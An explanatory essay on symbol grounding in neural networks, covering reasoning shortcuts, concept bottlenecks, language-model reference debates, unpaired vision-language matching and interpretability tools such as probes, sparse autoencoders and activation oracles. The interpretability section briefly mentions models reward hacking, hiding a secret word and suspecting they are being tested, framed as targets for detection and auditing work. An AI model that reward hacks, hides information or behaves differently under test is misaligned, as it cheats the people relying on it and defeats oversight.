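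Labelling only a few typical examples of each concept takes much less work than labelling every picture. The network must then assign each new picture to the concept whose examples it most resembles. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) reports that this provably reduces shortcuts even with one labelled example per concept, if the concepts are reasonably distinct. It also reports that existing versions need a new handmade training objective for each task. According to Marconato and colleagues, the examples work as well as full labels if each concept forms its own cluster.

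Another possibility is to train the same concepts on several tasks. If the driving network had learned from ordinary cars and emergency vehicles together, only 4 of the 27 remappings would have given correct answers for both. One of these is the intended mapping, and the other three are shortcuts that never miss a pedestrian and only misreport whether there is a red light when a pedestrian is present.

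The choice of tasks affects which shortcuts remain. In the example with two sums, Marconato and colleagues show that asking which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut. They recommend asking for the product as well as the sum, and say that only the correct reading is then possible. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 would get both sums and both products right, because neither depends on the order of the digits. Asking for the sum, the product and which digit is larger would remove this shortcut too.

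Reconstruction needs no labels, but it adds a decoder that must redraw the picture from the concepts, as in an autoencoder. If the network labeled both the 2 and the 5 as "4", the decoder couldn't reliably redraw the right digit. But it can learn to draw a 0 for "1" and a 1 for "0", so reconstruction doesn't rule out the flipped reading of the xor task. A decoder can push the network to use different symbols for different digits, but it can't ensure that each symbol has the right name. Reconstruction is also impractical for street scenes, where redrawing a pedestrian first requires separating the person from the background.

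Some remedies change how the network connects to the rules. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tied each output of the network to exactly one statement in the rules. In experiments with handwritten digits, this produced significantly fewer shortcuts than earlier methods that pass on soft probabilities.

If none of this is feasible, a system can at least report its uncertainty about each concept. The bears method trains 5 to 10 concept extractors on the same answers and rewards them for assigning different concepts. In the driving task, one extractor might label everything "red light" and another might label everything "pedestrian". Averaging their predictions gives high uncertainty for both concepts but low uncertainty for "green light", because only one reading of it fits.

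A single network of the usual kind can't represent this uncertainty, because it treats the concepts as independent. For an xor picture with the digits 1 and 0, a suitably cautious system would give the readings "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of one half each. But if each digit is independently 1 with a probability of one half, the reading "1, 1", which leads to the wrong answer, gets a probability of one quarter.

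| Remedy | What people have to provide | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Labels for many pictures | Every shortcut, if the labels cover enough combinations | Shortcuts in combinations without labels |
| A few examples per concept | Labels for those examples | As much as full labels, if the concepts form clusters | Concepts that look too varied or too similar |
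| Several tasks | Correct answers for each task | Shortcuts that fail any of the tasks | Shortcuts that pass them all |
| Reconstruction | A decoder, but no labels | Shortcuts that merge different things | Swapped names |
| Separate processing | A way to isolate each object | Shortcuts that mix up objects | Consistent misreadings of single objects |
| Ensembles | Computing time for several networks | Nothing | All shortcuts, but with a warning |

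Most of the successes come from digits and simple geometric scenes. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies, including concept labels and typical examples, that researchers have tried on a dataset of real driving scenes. None prevented every shortcut. An ensemble can reduce the labelling needed, because people can first label the concepts that its networks disagree about. In tests, this worked better than choosing pictures by the uncertainty of a single network.

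### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, people label the concepts but don't write the rules that connect them to the answer. One network learns from the labels to recognise concepts such as "red wings" and "curved beak", and a second part, usually a simple weighted sum, learns to predict the answer from them. The answer depends only on the named concepts, so people can read them as its explanation.

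However, a concept's value can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species of bird both have red wings, and the network outputs 0.90 for one and 0.99 for the other. Both values are close to the correct value of 1, but the second part can tell the species apart by checking whether the number is above 0.95. The "red wings" value then also encodes the species, much as LAPA's action labels carried part of the picture. If someone corrects the value to exactly 1, the answer for the first bird could change, even though the network had already recognised its red wings.

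Passing on only 0 or 1 would close this channel. But if a concept has few labels, a model could still use its zeros and ones to encode something else, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* notes that these models remain prone to leakage when labels are scarce.

Learning the rules also makes new shortcuts possible, in which the concepts and the rules are both wrong but their errors cancel out. Marconato and colleagues discuss a model that must output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The training data never contain an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct output for all the training pairs, but −1 for a 2 followed by a 3. Labels for the concepts help less here than with fixed rules, because a model can recognise the digits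 perfectly and still learn to subtract.

### Proofs about pedestrians

Formal verification aims to prove that a system has some property for every input in a given range, instead of testing it on examples. For a self-driving car, an engineer might want to prove that it always stops for pedestrians. No one can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the proof has to use a trained network for the definition, possibly one from another company. It then shows that for every image *x* in the range,

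if pedestrian(*x*) = 1, then action(*x*) = stop

Suppose an emergency vehicle's network labels pedestrians "red light" and never uses the symbol "pedestrian". The statement "if the network outputs 'pedestrian', the vehicle stops" is then true, because its "if" part is false for every image. A correct checker would confirm it even though the vehicle drives at pedestrians. The proof would also succeed if the network had swapped the two names, in which case the vehicle would stop at red lights, which it is allowed to pass, but not for pedestrians.

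The proof is useful because it shows that nothing can go wrong between the symbol and the brakes. If the symbol misses one real pedestrian in a thousand, the proof covers the other 999. But engineers have to measure that rate on pictures in which people have labelled the pedestrians, and it may not hold on roads that look different from the ones pictured.

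## Whether language models connect words to what they stand for

Unlike Latplan, which has to find its own symbols in pictures, a language model starts with symbols, because its training text consists of tokens, mostly words and pieces of words that people wrote. It learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Training on text requires no pictures and no rules about what a word may refer to. Any link to perception often comes later, when engineers also give the model vectors computed from images.

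### Two tokens for one word

If a model reads "book" in a description of a scene and then produces "book" in a reply, it may only be copying a token. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, ruled this out by giving each word two tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, with no link between them at the start of training. They trained small models from scratch on CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, for instance that a child runs to the toy box, and these notes served as the scene descriptions.

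In a typical test, the scene tokens describe a child who asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The model has to predict the spoken token "book". For comparison, the same test runs with a different noun in the scene, such as "toy". The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right word:

*s*(word | context) = −log *P*(word | context)

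The gain for a noun *v* is the average of

*s*(spoken *v* | scene with *u*) − *s*(spoken *v* | scene with *v*)

over 99 other nouns *u* and ten sentence templates. Suppose the model gives the spoken "book" a probability of 0.04 after a scene with a book and 0.01 after a scene with a toy. The gain for that comparison is log 4, or about 1.39.

Wu and colleagues used 100 nouns from a standard checklist of young children's vocabulary that each occurred at least 100 times in both forms. The test sentences did not appear in training. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, surprisal fell throughout training after a matching scene but soon stopped falling after a mismatched one.

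The two tokens for a word often occur near each other in the transcripts, so the model might only have memorised which tokens go together. To check this, Wu and colleagues counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both tokens for each noun. The logarithm of this count predicted a noun's gain increasingly well early in training, then less well later, although the gain kept growing. They conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the link. The result shows that the later differences between nouns have some other source, but a stricter test would remove every stretch in which a noun's two tokens appear together and check whether the model still connects them.

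### The heads that carry the link

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which let one position in the text draw information from earlier positions. In the 12-layer model, information flowed most strongly from the scene token to the spoken word in layers 7 to 9. Wu and colleagues identified "aggregate heads", defined as those that direct at least 30% of their measured influence from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word. They then set these heads' output to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers.

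| Type of scene | Aggregate heads (average) | Surprisal with all heads on | With random heads off | With aggregate heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 7 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Photographs, looser definition | 34 | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |
| Photographs, stricter definition | 13 | 7.69 | 7.87 | 8.40 |

In the text version, switching off random heads made no difference. Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal by 0.85, which, with natural logarithms, cuts the typical probability of the right word by more than half. Heads in earlier layers that gather information into the scene token did not matter in this test.

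The version with photographs used recorded questions and answers about each picture. DINOv2, an image network trained on pictures without any text, turned each photograph into vectors for small patches, which replaced the scene tokens. An image generator created mismatches by repainting the part of the picture that showed the object. Here a head counted as an aggregate head if at least 70% of its influence on the text, or 90% in the stricter version, came from patches inside a box around the object. The gain was smaller than with text but followed the same pattern. Switching off random heads also did some harm, so only part of the rise in surprisal is due to the link itself.

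An older type of network, the LSTM, showed almost no gain. It learned which tokens occur together but made little use of this for prediction. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the way an LSTM compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size running memory and cannot look up a particular earlier token. Compression can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba-2, a newer network that also has a fixed-size memory, did learn the link. The LSTMs they tested also had only four layers.

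In the main experiment, the "scene" is text. A transcriber saw the book, recognised it and typed the word, so the model learned to connect one human symbol with another. Similarly, someone could learn from a Chinese-Korean dictionary that two words correspond without knowing what either means. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can be viewed as a study of "symbol binding", the way symbols connect to one another.

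The photographs are better evidence of grounding. Nobody had named the patches, and a causal chain runs from the object to the photograph, the vectors, the attention heads and the word. This closely resembles Harnad's detector for "horse". Both rely on a teacher, and here the teachers were the people who supplied the words for each picture. Wu and colleagues found many heads with the same pattern in LLaVA, a full-sized model that accepts images, but did not systematically test them by switching them off. Also, LLaVA's image vectors come from CLIP, a network that had already learned from captions.

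### Matching words to pictures without any pairs

In these experiments, the model always receives the scene and the words together, whereas the learner with the Chinese/Chinese dictionary has only the words. Researchers can test how much the relations among words reveal about what they stand for by training one network on pictures and another on text, then trying to match the two without ever showing a picture with its name.

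Suppose the text network gives "cat" and "dog" a similarity of 0.8, "dog" and "airplane" 0.2, and "cat" and "airplane" 0.1. The image network has three unnamed groups of pictures. Groups A and B have a similarity of 0.7, A and C 0.2, and B and C 0.1. The best match pairs A with "dog", B with "cat" and C with "airplane". The squared differences between the similarities then add up to 0.01, compared with 0.03 if "cat" and "dog" are swapped.

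Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, applied this idea to more than 30 image networks and 27 language networks. Let *X* contain the similarities between categories of pictures and *Y* those between words. The task is to find the assignment *π* of words to categories that minimises

Σ *l*(*X*ᵢⱼ, *Y*_π(i)π(j))

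where *l* measures how far two similarities differ, and the sum runs over all pairs of categories. Ten categories allow 10! = 3,628,800 assignments, few enough for a computer to check them all. With DINOv2, the best assignment was right for 80% of the categories in one standard set of ten and for all of them in another, against 10% by chance. Methods that settle for a nearly optimal assignment often did little better than chance.

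Someone had already sorted these pictures into categories. When a program grouped them by similarity instead, the best combination of networks named 51.1% of the pictures correctly. To test larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues selected categories from two sets of 100, choosing those whose similarities agreed best across pictures and words. Selecting them this way requires knowing the right answers. Matching worked well for many of these selections with fewer than 40 categories, but got worse as they added more.

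*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to whole collections of photographs and captions. Its method, GeoWarP, groups the picture vectors and the caption vectors into 30 clusters each and matches the clusters by their similarities. It then alternates between pairing individual pictures with captions as well as the current map allows and finding the rotation that best aligns those pairs. The text collection used for fitting did not include any of the pictures' own captions.

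GeoWarP ranked an average of 15.4% of captions ahead of the right one, or 1,540 out of 10,000, compared with 50% by chance. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, would rank about six out of 10,000 ahead. GeoWarP's matches are therefore good enough to find the right kind of scene but seldom the right caption. It made almost no errors when it matched one text network to another. Two networks that both learned from language evidently arrange their vectors in nearly the same way, while the vectors for pictures and words are arranged only roughly alike.

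*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports an accuracy of 86.0% on ten categories of pictures, compared with about 80% for the best result from the older GeoWarP. The paper's text network was trained with a method from the same family as LeJEPA. Training on the same texts to predict the next token failed, so the result doesn't necessarily carry over to ordinary language models.

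Yin, Mao and colleagues (*From Pairwise to Collective*, 2026) found that matching one image network with one text network failed in 68 of 105 runs. They then combined seven versions of image networks into one set of vectors and three text networks into another. Combining them requires no captioned pictures, because all the image networks process the same pictures and all the text networks process the same texts. Every run with the combined vectors succeeded, and the average share of captions ranked ahead of the right one fell from 14.6% to 1.0%. Across ten collections of pictures, some with many categories, the average accuracy in naming a picture rose only from 10.9% to 19.6%.

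Failed matches are also hard to detect. The score that the methods maximise can be high for a wrong match, and the usual measures of how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged require known pairs. Yin and colleagues detected failures on one collection by checking whether other pairs of networks supported the same matches.

### What this means for the dictionary

These results count against the claim that the relations among words would fit almost any set of referents equally well. In the ten-category experiments, the matching program found a mostly correct assignment among millions without any examples. The results don't refute Harnad's weaker claim that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary, because the program has pictures as well as words, which makes it closer to the codebreaker.

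The method works only where words and pictures share enough structure. As Schnaus and colleagues pointed out in 2025, a concept such as "freedom of speech" may have no counterpart among pictures. Symmetry is another obstacle. If cats and dogs had the same similarities to everything else, nothing would show which was which, just as nothing in Bonet and Geffner's graph of the 8-puzzle distinguishes left from right. The captions also described visible scenes, unlike much of the text on the web.

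In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière cite related evidence that GPT-3, which had learned only from text, could work out the numerical codes for some colour words after seeing the codes for others. Yet they don't think relations among words are enough for reference, because indefinitely many networks of words could be coherent, and something outside the network has to determine which one fits the actual world. In the matching experiments, a separate program connects the text network to the pictures. Before that program runs, the text network has a structure that someone could attach to the world fairly easily, but it has no access to the pictures.

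### The argument that language models go around the problem

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, which Floridi wrote with Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé, compares two ways of answering a question. Let *h* be a person's situation, including what they know and what they want to find out. In the first, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. This gives *P*_human(*h*), the set of statements that an ideally careful reader could draw from those texts. In the second, the person writes a prompt, the model produces an output, and the person interprets it. This gives a set of statements *P*_AI(*h*). The model's answer is sound if

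*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

so that everything the person takes from the output also has support in the texts. Any other statement is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. A sound answer can also be false, if the texts are wrong. And if people in different situations write the same prompt, only statements with support in all those situations are safe. For instance, if one person asks "How long should I boil it?" about an egg and another about a potato, the model can't safely give either of them a number of minutes.

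A person who is unsure what colour snow is can go and look. In Floridi, Jia and Tohmé's analysis, a language model has no such direct access to the world, and people also have to interpret its output. They conclude that the model circumvents the grounding problem by using meanings that people have already grounded, and that hallucinations are intrinsic to this design.

This conclusion follows easily from even the weaker version of the zero semantic commitment condition, because the model starts with a ready-made human vocabulary. The harder question is whether a connection through other people's words can count as the model's own. The formal framework doesn't answer it, because it has an arrow for a person's experience of the world but none from the world to the texts, which is the connection the opposing argument relies on.

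### The argument that language models can refer

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (preprint 2023, final version February 2026) argues that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world if they carry information about those things and if training selected them because they carry it. The second condition comes from selection-based theories of meaning.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people write about a world they perceive and act in, so their text carries information about that world. The connection is indirect, as it is when most people learn about quarks or ancient cities. For the second, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training rewards accurate answers about the world, it preserves internal states that help produce them.

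They argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Language models trained on the moves of a board game have developed internal states that track the position of the pieces, and these states affect which moves the models predict. In the 8-puzzle, the legal moves depend only on where the gap is, so tracking the gap would help a model trained on random sequences of "up", "down", "left" and "right", but tracking the tiles would not. If the sequences came from people solving the puzzle, tracking the tiles could also help. As with DeepSym, what the model learns to represent depends on what helps it predict.

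*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes the second condition. It argues that before fine-tuning, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers all believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. They will give a high rating to an answer that repeats this and a low rating to a correct one. Training then selects states that track what the raters believe, much as it selected the autoencoder's unit for black squares instead of gaps. If the raters' beliefs are usually true, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the model tracks those beliefs or the truth.

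This objection is strong when people rate answers by opinion, but weaker when a computer checks them, for example by running a program the model wrote, because success then doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the answer. The same article argues that a model needn't represent the world to be competent about it. For someone who only wants true answers, a model that tracks well-founded beliefs may do just as well.

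Another worry is that the conditions are too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on a 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that such a device represents something, because they don't claim that representation involves understanding, consciousness or a mind. This makes their conclusion easier to defend but more modest than it first sounds. They add that a model's states may represent features of the world for which people have no concepts. Cojocariu agrees with them that reference is the relevant kind of grounding, but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

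### Harnad's answer and the recorded lives

Harnad uses "indirect grounding" for learning a word, such as "zebra", from a description. In his view, this can't replace direct grounding in experience, because a learner who had only descriptions could explain words only with other words. He therefore thinks that Coelho Mollo and Millière miss the point. Someone who reads about quarks already understands many of the words in the explanation, whereas a model trained only on text has no directly grounded words. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that such complete dependence on other people differs substantially from the biological case, but don't think it rules out reference.

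They also criticise Harnad's own solution, arguing that connecting "horse" to a sensory image connects one representation to another and doesn't explain how the image comes to be about horses. This criticism seems hasty, because in Harnad's scheme horses cause the images and feedback selects the features that the detector uses, so the scheme appears to meet both of their conditions. The dispute is mainly about whether a system without senses of its own could meet those conditions.

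*The Vector Grounding Problem* discusses two thought experiments that suggest opposite answers to whether language models connect words to what they stand for. In the first, from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on neighbouring islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in their place. It has never seen a coconut, and its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it.

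In the second scenario, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do over their whole lives, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would connect the word "coconut" with the sight of one and with the movements for opening it. But like a language model, it would learn only from data that other people had produced. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that links to sensory data are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, though they accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does.

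By the same reasoning, they hold that adding a camera or a robot body doesn't give a model reference unless training selects internal states because they guide successful behaviour. Some recent robot models come closer to meeting this condition, because they learn from images, language and movements together, and training favours states that help them choose successful actions. Harnad's demand for direct grounding is also easier to apply to these systems than to a chatbot.

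The network trained on recorded lives would also differ from a language model on Harnad's test of identification. If someone connected it to a camera that produced the same kind of data as the implants, it could presumably recognise a coconut at once. A model trained only on text would first need a link between its words and the camera's images. The matching experiments suggest that a program could find a rough version of that link without any labelled pictures.

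## Reading a network's internal features and relying on them

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers search activations for features, which are single units or directions that seem to represent something, and give them names such as "legal citation". A feature may play no part in the network's own processing, or it may play a part that its name doesn't describe.

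The autoencoder's unit for the top left cell of the 8-puzzle could easily get the wrong name, even though the decoder uses it to paint that corner. A researcher who watched it respond to the gap would probably call it "gap", but in dim pictures it also responds to the night-sky tile. A feature can also have the right name and no role in what the network does. Suppose the pictures come from two cameras with slightly different colours, and some direction in the network's activity differs between them. The name "camera 2" would be accurate for that direction even if no later step used it.

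Naming features brings back Harnad's worry about the calculator. The researcher supplies the word "gap", so any meaning that comes with the word is parasitic, and the label doesn't change what the unit means. But unlike the meaning of the numeral "2", which people decided, a feature's label is a claim about the network that an experiment can prove wrong.

### From activity to label

Some researchers start with a concept and look for it using a probe, a small classifier that they train on activations from labelled inputs. The simplest kind computes

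*P*(concept | *h*) = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, and training chooses the direction *w* and the constant *b*. If the probe works on new inputs, the activation contains information about the concept in an easily readable form. The network may still make no use of it, as with the two cameras. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the company Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by cheating. Its probes detect the signal in real time. That can be useful even if the signal doesn't cause the cheating.

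Other researchers start with the activity. A single neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts, so they train a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into more specific parts. It works much like Latplan's state autoencoder, but its input is an activation instead of a picture:

*z* = TopK(*Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Vz* + *c*

Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and *ĥ*. The code *z* has many more latent variables than *h* has numbers, but TopK keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each active latent variable adds one fixed direction, a column of *V*, to the reconstruction.

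Like Latplan's unreadable bits, these latent variables have no names. There can be millions of them, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a program that uses a language model to write and test labels for them. Usually, researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most and ask the model for a label that fits them. A model then reads new passages and uses the label to predict which ones activate the feature. Researchers can also strengthen or remove the feature and see whether the network's behaviour changes as they would expect from the label.

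A wrong label can pass a test on new inputs. Suppose 5% of the puzzle pictures are dim, and the gap and the night-sky tile are in the corner equally often. The unit responds to the gap in every picture but to the tile only in dim ones, so about 95% of its responses are to the gap. In a test with 100 pictures that activate the unit and 100 that don't, the label "gap" would be right about 195 times out of 200. The label "black square" would do even better, but people would only try it if they already suspected that the night-sky tile matters.

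### Good scores on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good label score shows that a network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, on copies with random weights, and on the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector each time a word occurred, so nothing in its input identified the word.

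For each sparse autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used each feature's label to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. For the largest model, the scores of the trained network and its random copies overlapped, while the control did little better than guessing. For the smallest model, the random copies scored noticeably lower than the trained network.

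Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input *x* is the sum of a few hidden features *z*, each with its own direction, so that *x* = *Dz* + noise. Multiplying by any matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W*(noise)

This is again a sum of the same few features, but in new directions. An untrained network can therefore contain a feature that responds only to the word "lion", and the label "lion" describes it correctly. But training hasn't selected this feature for any purpose, so on a selection-based theory it represents nothing. A label score measures how well a description fits the inputs that activate a feature, so a feature can score well even in a network that has learned nothing.

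Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks. They also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is a token's share of that activity. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In the random copies it stayed lower and the features didn't become more complex. A label such as "lion" is therefore weak evidence of learning, and a label that covers many different words in a late layer is better evidence.

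Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite one in which label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models, and another in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess in this respect because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, while a useful chess concept, such as a fork, needn't be rare.

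### One network, several dictionaries

The set of features also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They compared two autoencoders by pairing each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

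Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder, so Paulo and Belrose paired the features twice, once by each direction. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. In a small model, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared, and in Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 were. When they trained nine sparse autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

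Unshared features had lower scores on average, but some had very good labels, so they weren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72, though its similarity to its partner in the other sparse autoencoder was only 0.10.

If another random seed would have produced different features, the absence of a deception feature from one list is weak evidence that the network has none. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features and then check that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not as a complete list of what the network uses.

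The differences are partly due to the method. Longer training increased the overlap, and an older type of sparse autoencoder with a different penalty was more stable. Earlier studies of that type, with fewer features, had found that more than 90% of the features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima in which training can end. Locatello and colleagues' theorem describes a deeper problem, in which two codes can't be told apart from the data even after perfect training.

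Another reply is to avoid the extra dictionary and use the model's own neurons, which are the same for every researcher who studies that model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) do this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and a readout of their effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Using neurons removes the dependence on a sparse autoencoder's seed, but people or language models still have to supply the descriptions.

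### Changing a feature to see what happens

If a label is right, changing the feature should change the network's behaviour as the label predicts. In the classic example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model in 2022 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Their probes could read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. They then altered the activations so that the probe read a different piece on one square, and the model's predictions mostly changed to moves legal on the altered board. The model therefore used this information, unlike the colour difference between the two cameras.

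The first probes had to be small neural networks because linear ones did badly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well on the same model if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". The two sets of labels are equivalent if you know whose turn it is, but the model has to predict moves for both players, and with "mine" and "yours" the same rule works for either.

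Intervening on a feature shows how the network uses it but doesn't show which inputs activate it. If someone forces the puzzle unit to 1, the decoder paints a black square in the corner, and the planner evaluates moves that slide a tile into it. The planner's behavior fits the label "gap". But to discover that a dark tile also activates the unit, someone has to show the network a dark tile, because this experiment can't reveal it.

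Even careful interventions may not single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standard of validity. The paper compares two ways to explain small trained networks. One starts with an algorithm and looks for the parts of the network that carry it out. The other starts with the parts that matter and looks for the algorithm they carry out. Two explanations conflict if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network's activity. In the experiments, many conflicting explanations passed strict causal tests.

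Different algorithms can compute the "exclusive or" of two bits. A network could compute "*A* or *B*" and "*A* and *B*", then answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. It could also compute "*A* without *B*" and "*B* without *A*", then answer 1 if either is true. Both algorithms give the same answers for all inputs, so a researcher can only tell which one the network uses by examining its inner workings. If both also pass every test of those workings, the researcher has no grounds for claiming that the network uses one rather than the other.

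Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this kind of research in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They require an explanation to describe causes inside the model and to be falsifiable, and argue that its fit to the model is then well defined. But they say the research's success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Even if fit is well defined, several explanations could fit equally well.

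In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving safety problems directly, with experiments to measure progress. This shift makes the lack of a unique explanation less troubling. If two conflicting explanations both correctly predict when a model will cheat, an engineer can use either one. The conflict becomes a problem only when the explanations give different predictions for a new situation.

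### Translating activity into sentences

Some newer tools describe activations in whole sentences. *LatentQA* introduced a model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains such models on a wider range of tasks. An oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, which are replaced with activations from the target model. The oracle is trained on questions with known answers, such as what the target's instructions were or which words came just before the activations. It is then tested on different kinds of tasks, such as finding a secret word that the target has learned to hide.

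An oracle's answer can be hard to judge because, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, it is plain text with no sign of how certain the oracle is. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough. A negative answer is also weak evidence, because an activation can contain information that the oracle can't put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

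Natural language autoencoders don't need questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a text *t* of a few paragraphs, and the reconstructor uses only the text to produce an estimate *ĥ*. Training reduces ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

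1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. For three Claude models, it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that it used this indirect method because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check an explanation directly. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the score compares vectors and doesn't measure whether the text is true. The two networks could converge on a private code, as Steels's robots can converge on words without settling what the words refer to. In some early runs, the text did turn into gibberish while the score kept rising.

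Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely prevented this by first training both networks on summaries written by Claude. They checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points, and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information isn't in the exact wording. But these checks would miss a consistent swap. If the verbaliser wrote "Tuesday" whenever the activation meant "Friday", the French translation would contain "mardi", and the reconstructor could learn to read it as "Friday". Only tests with known answers can detect such a swap.

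The verbalisers' results on tests of this kind improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the score of the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The explanations also contained many false statements about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a text about Korean history, one explanation mentioned a historical source that the text didn't name. Statements about themes were more reliable than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

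Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use as a check on individual statements. All these tests concern statements about the input, which researchers can compare with the text. They don't give an error rate for the statements auditors care about most, such as a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

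### Experiments on the translations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to change the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the change succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

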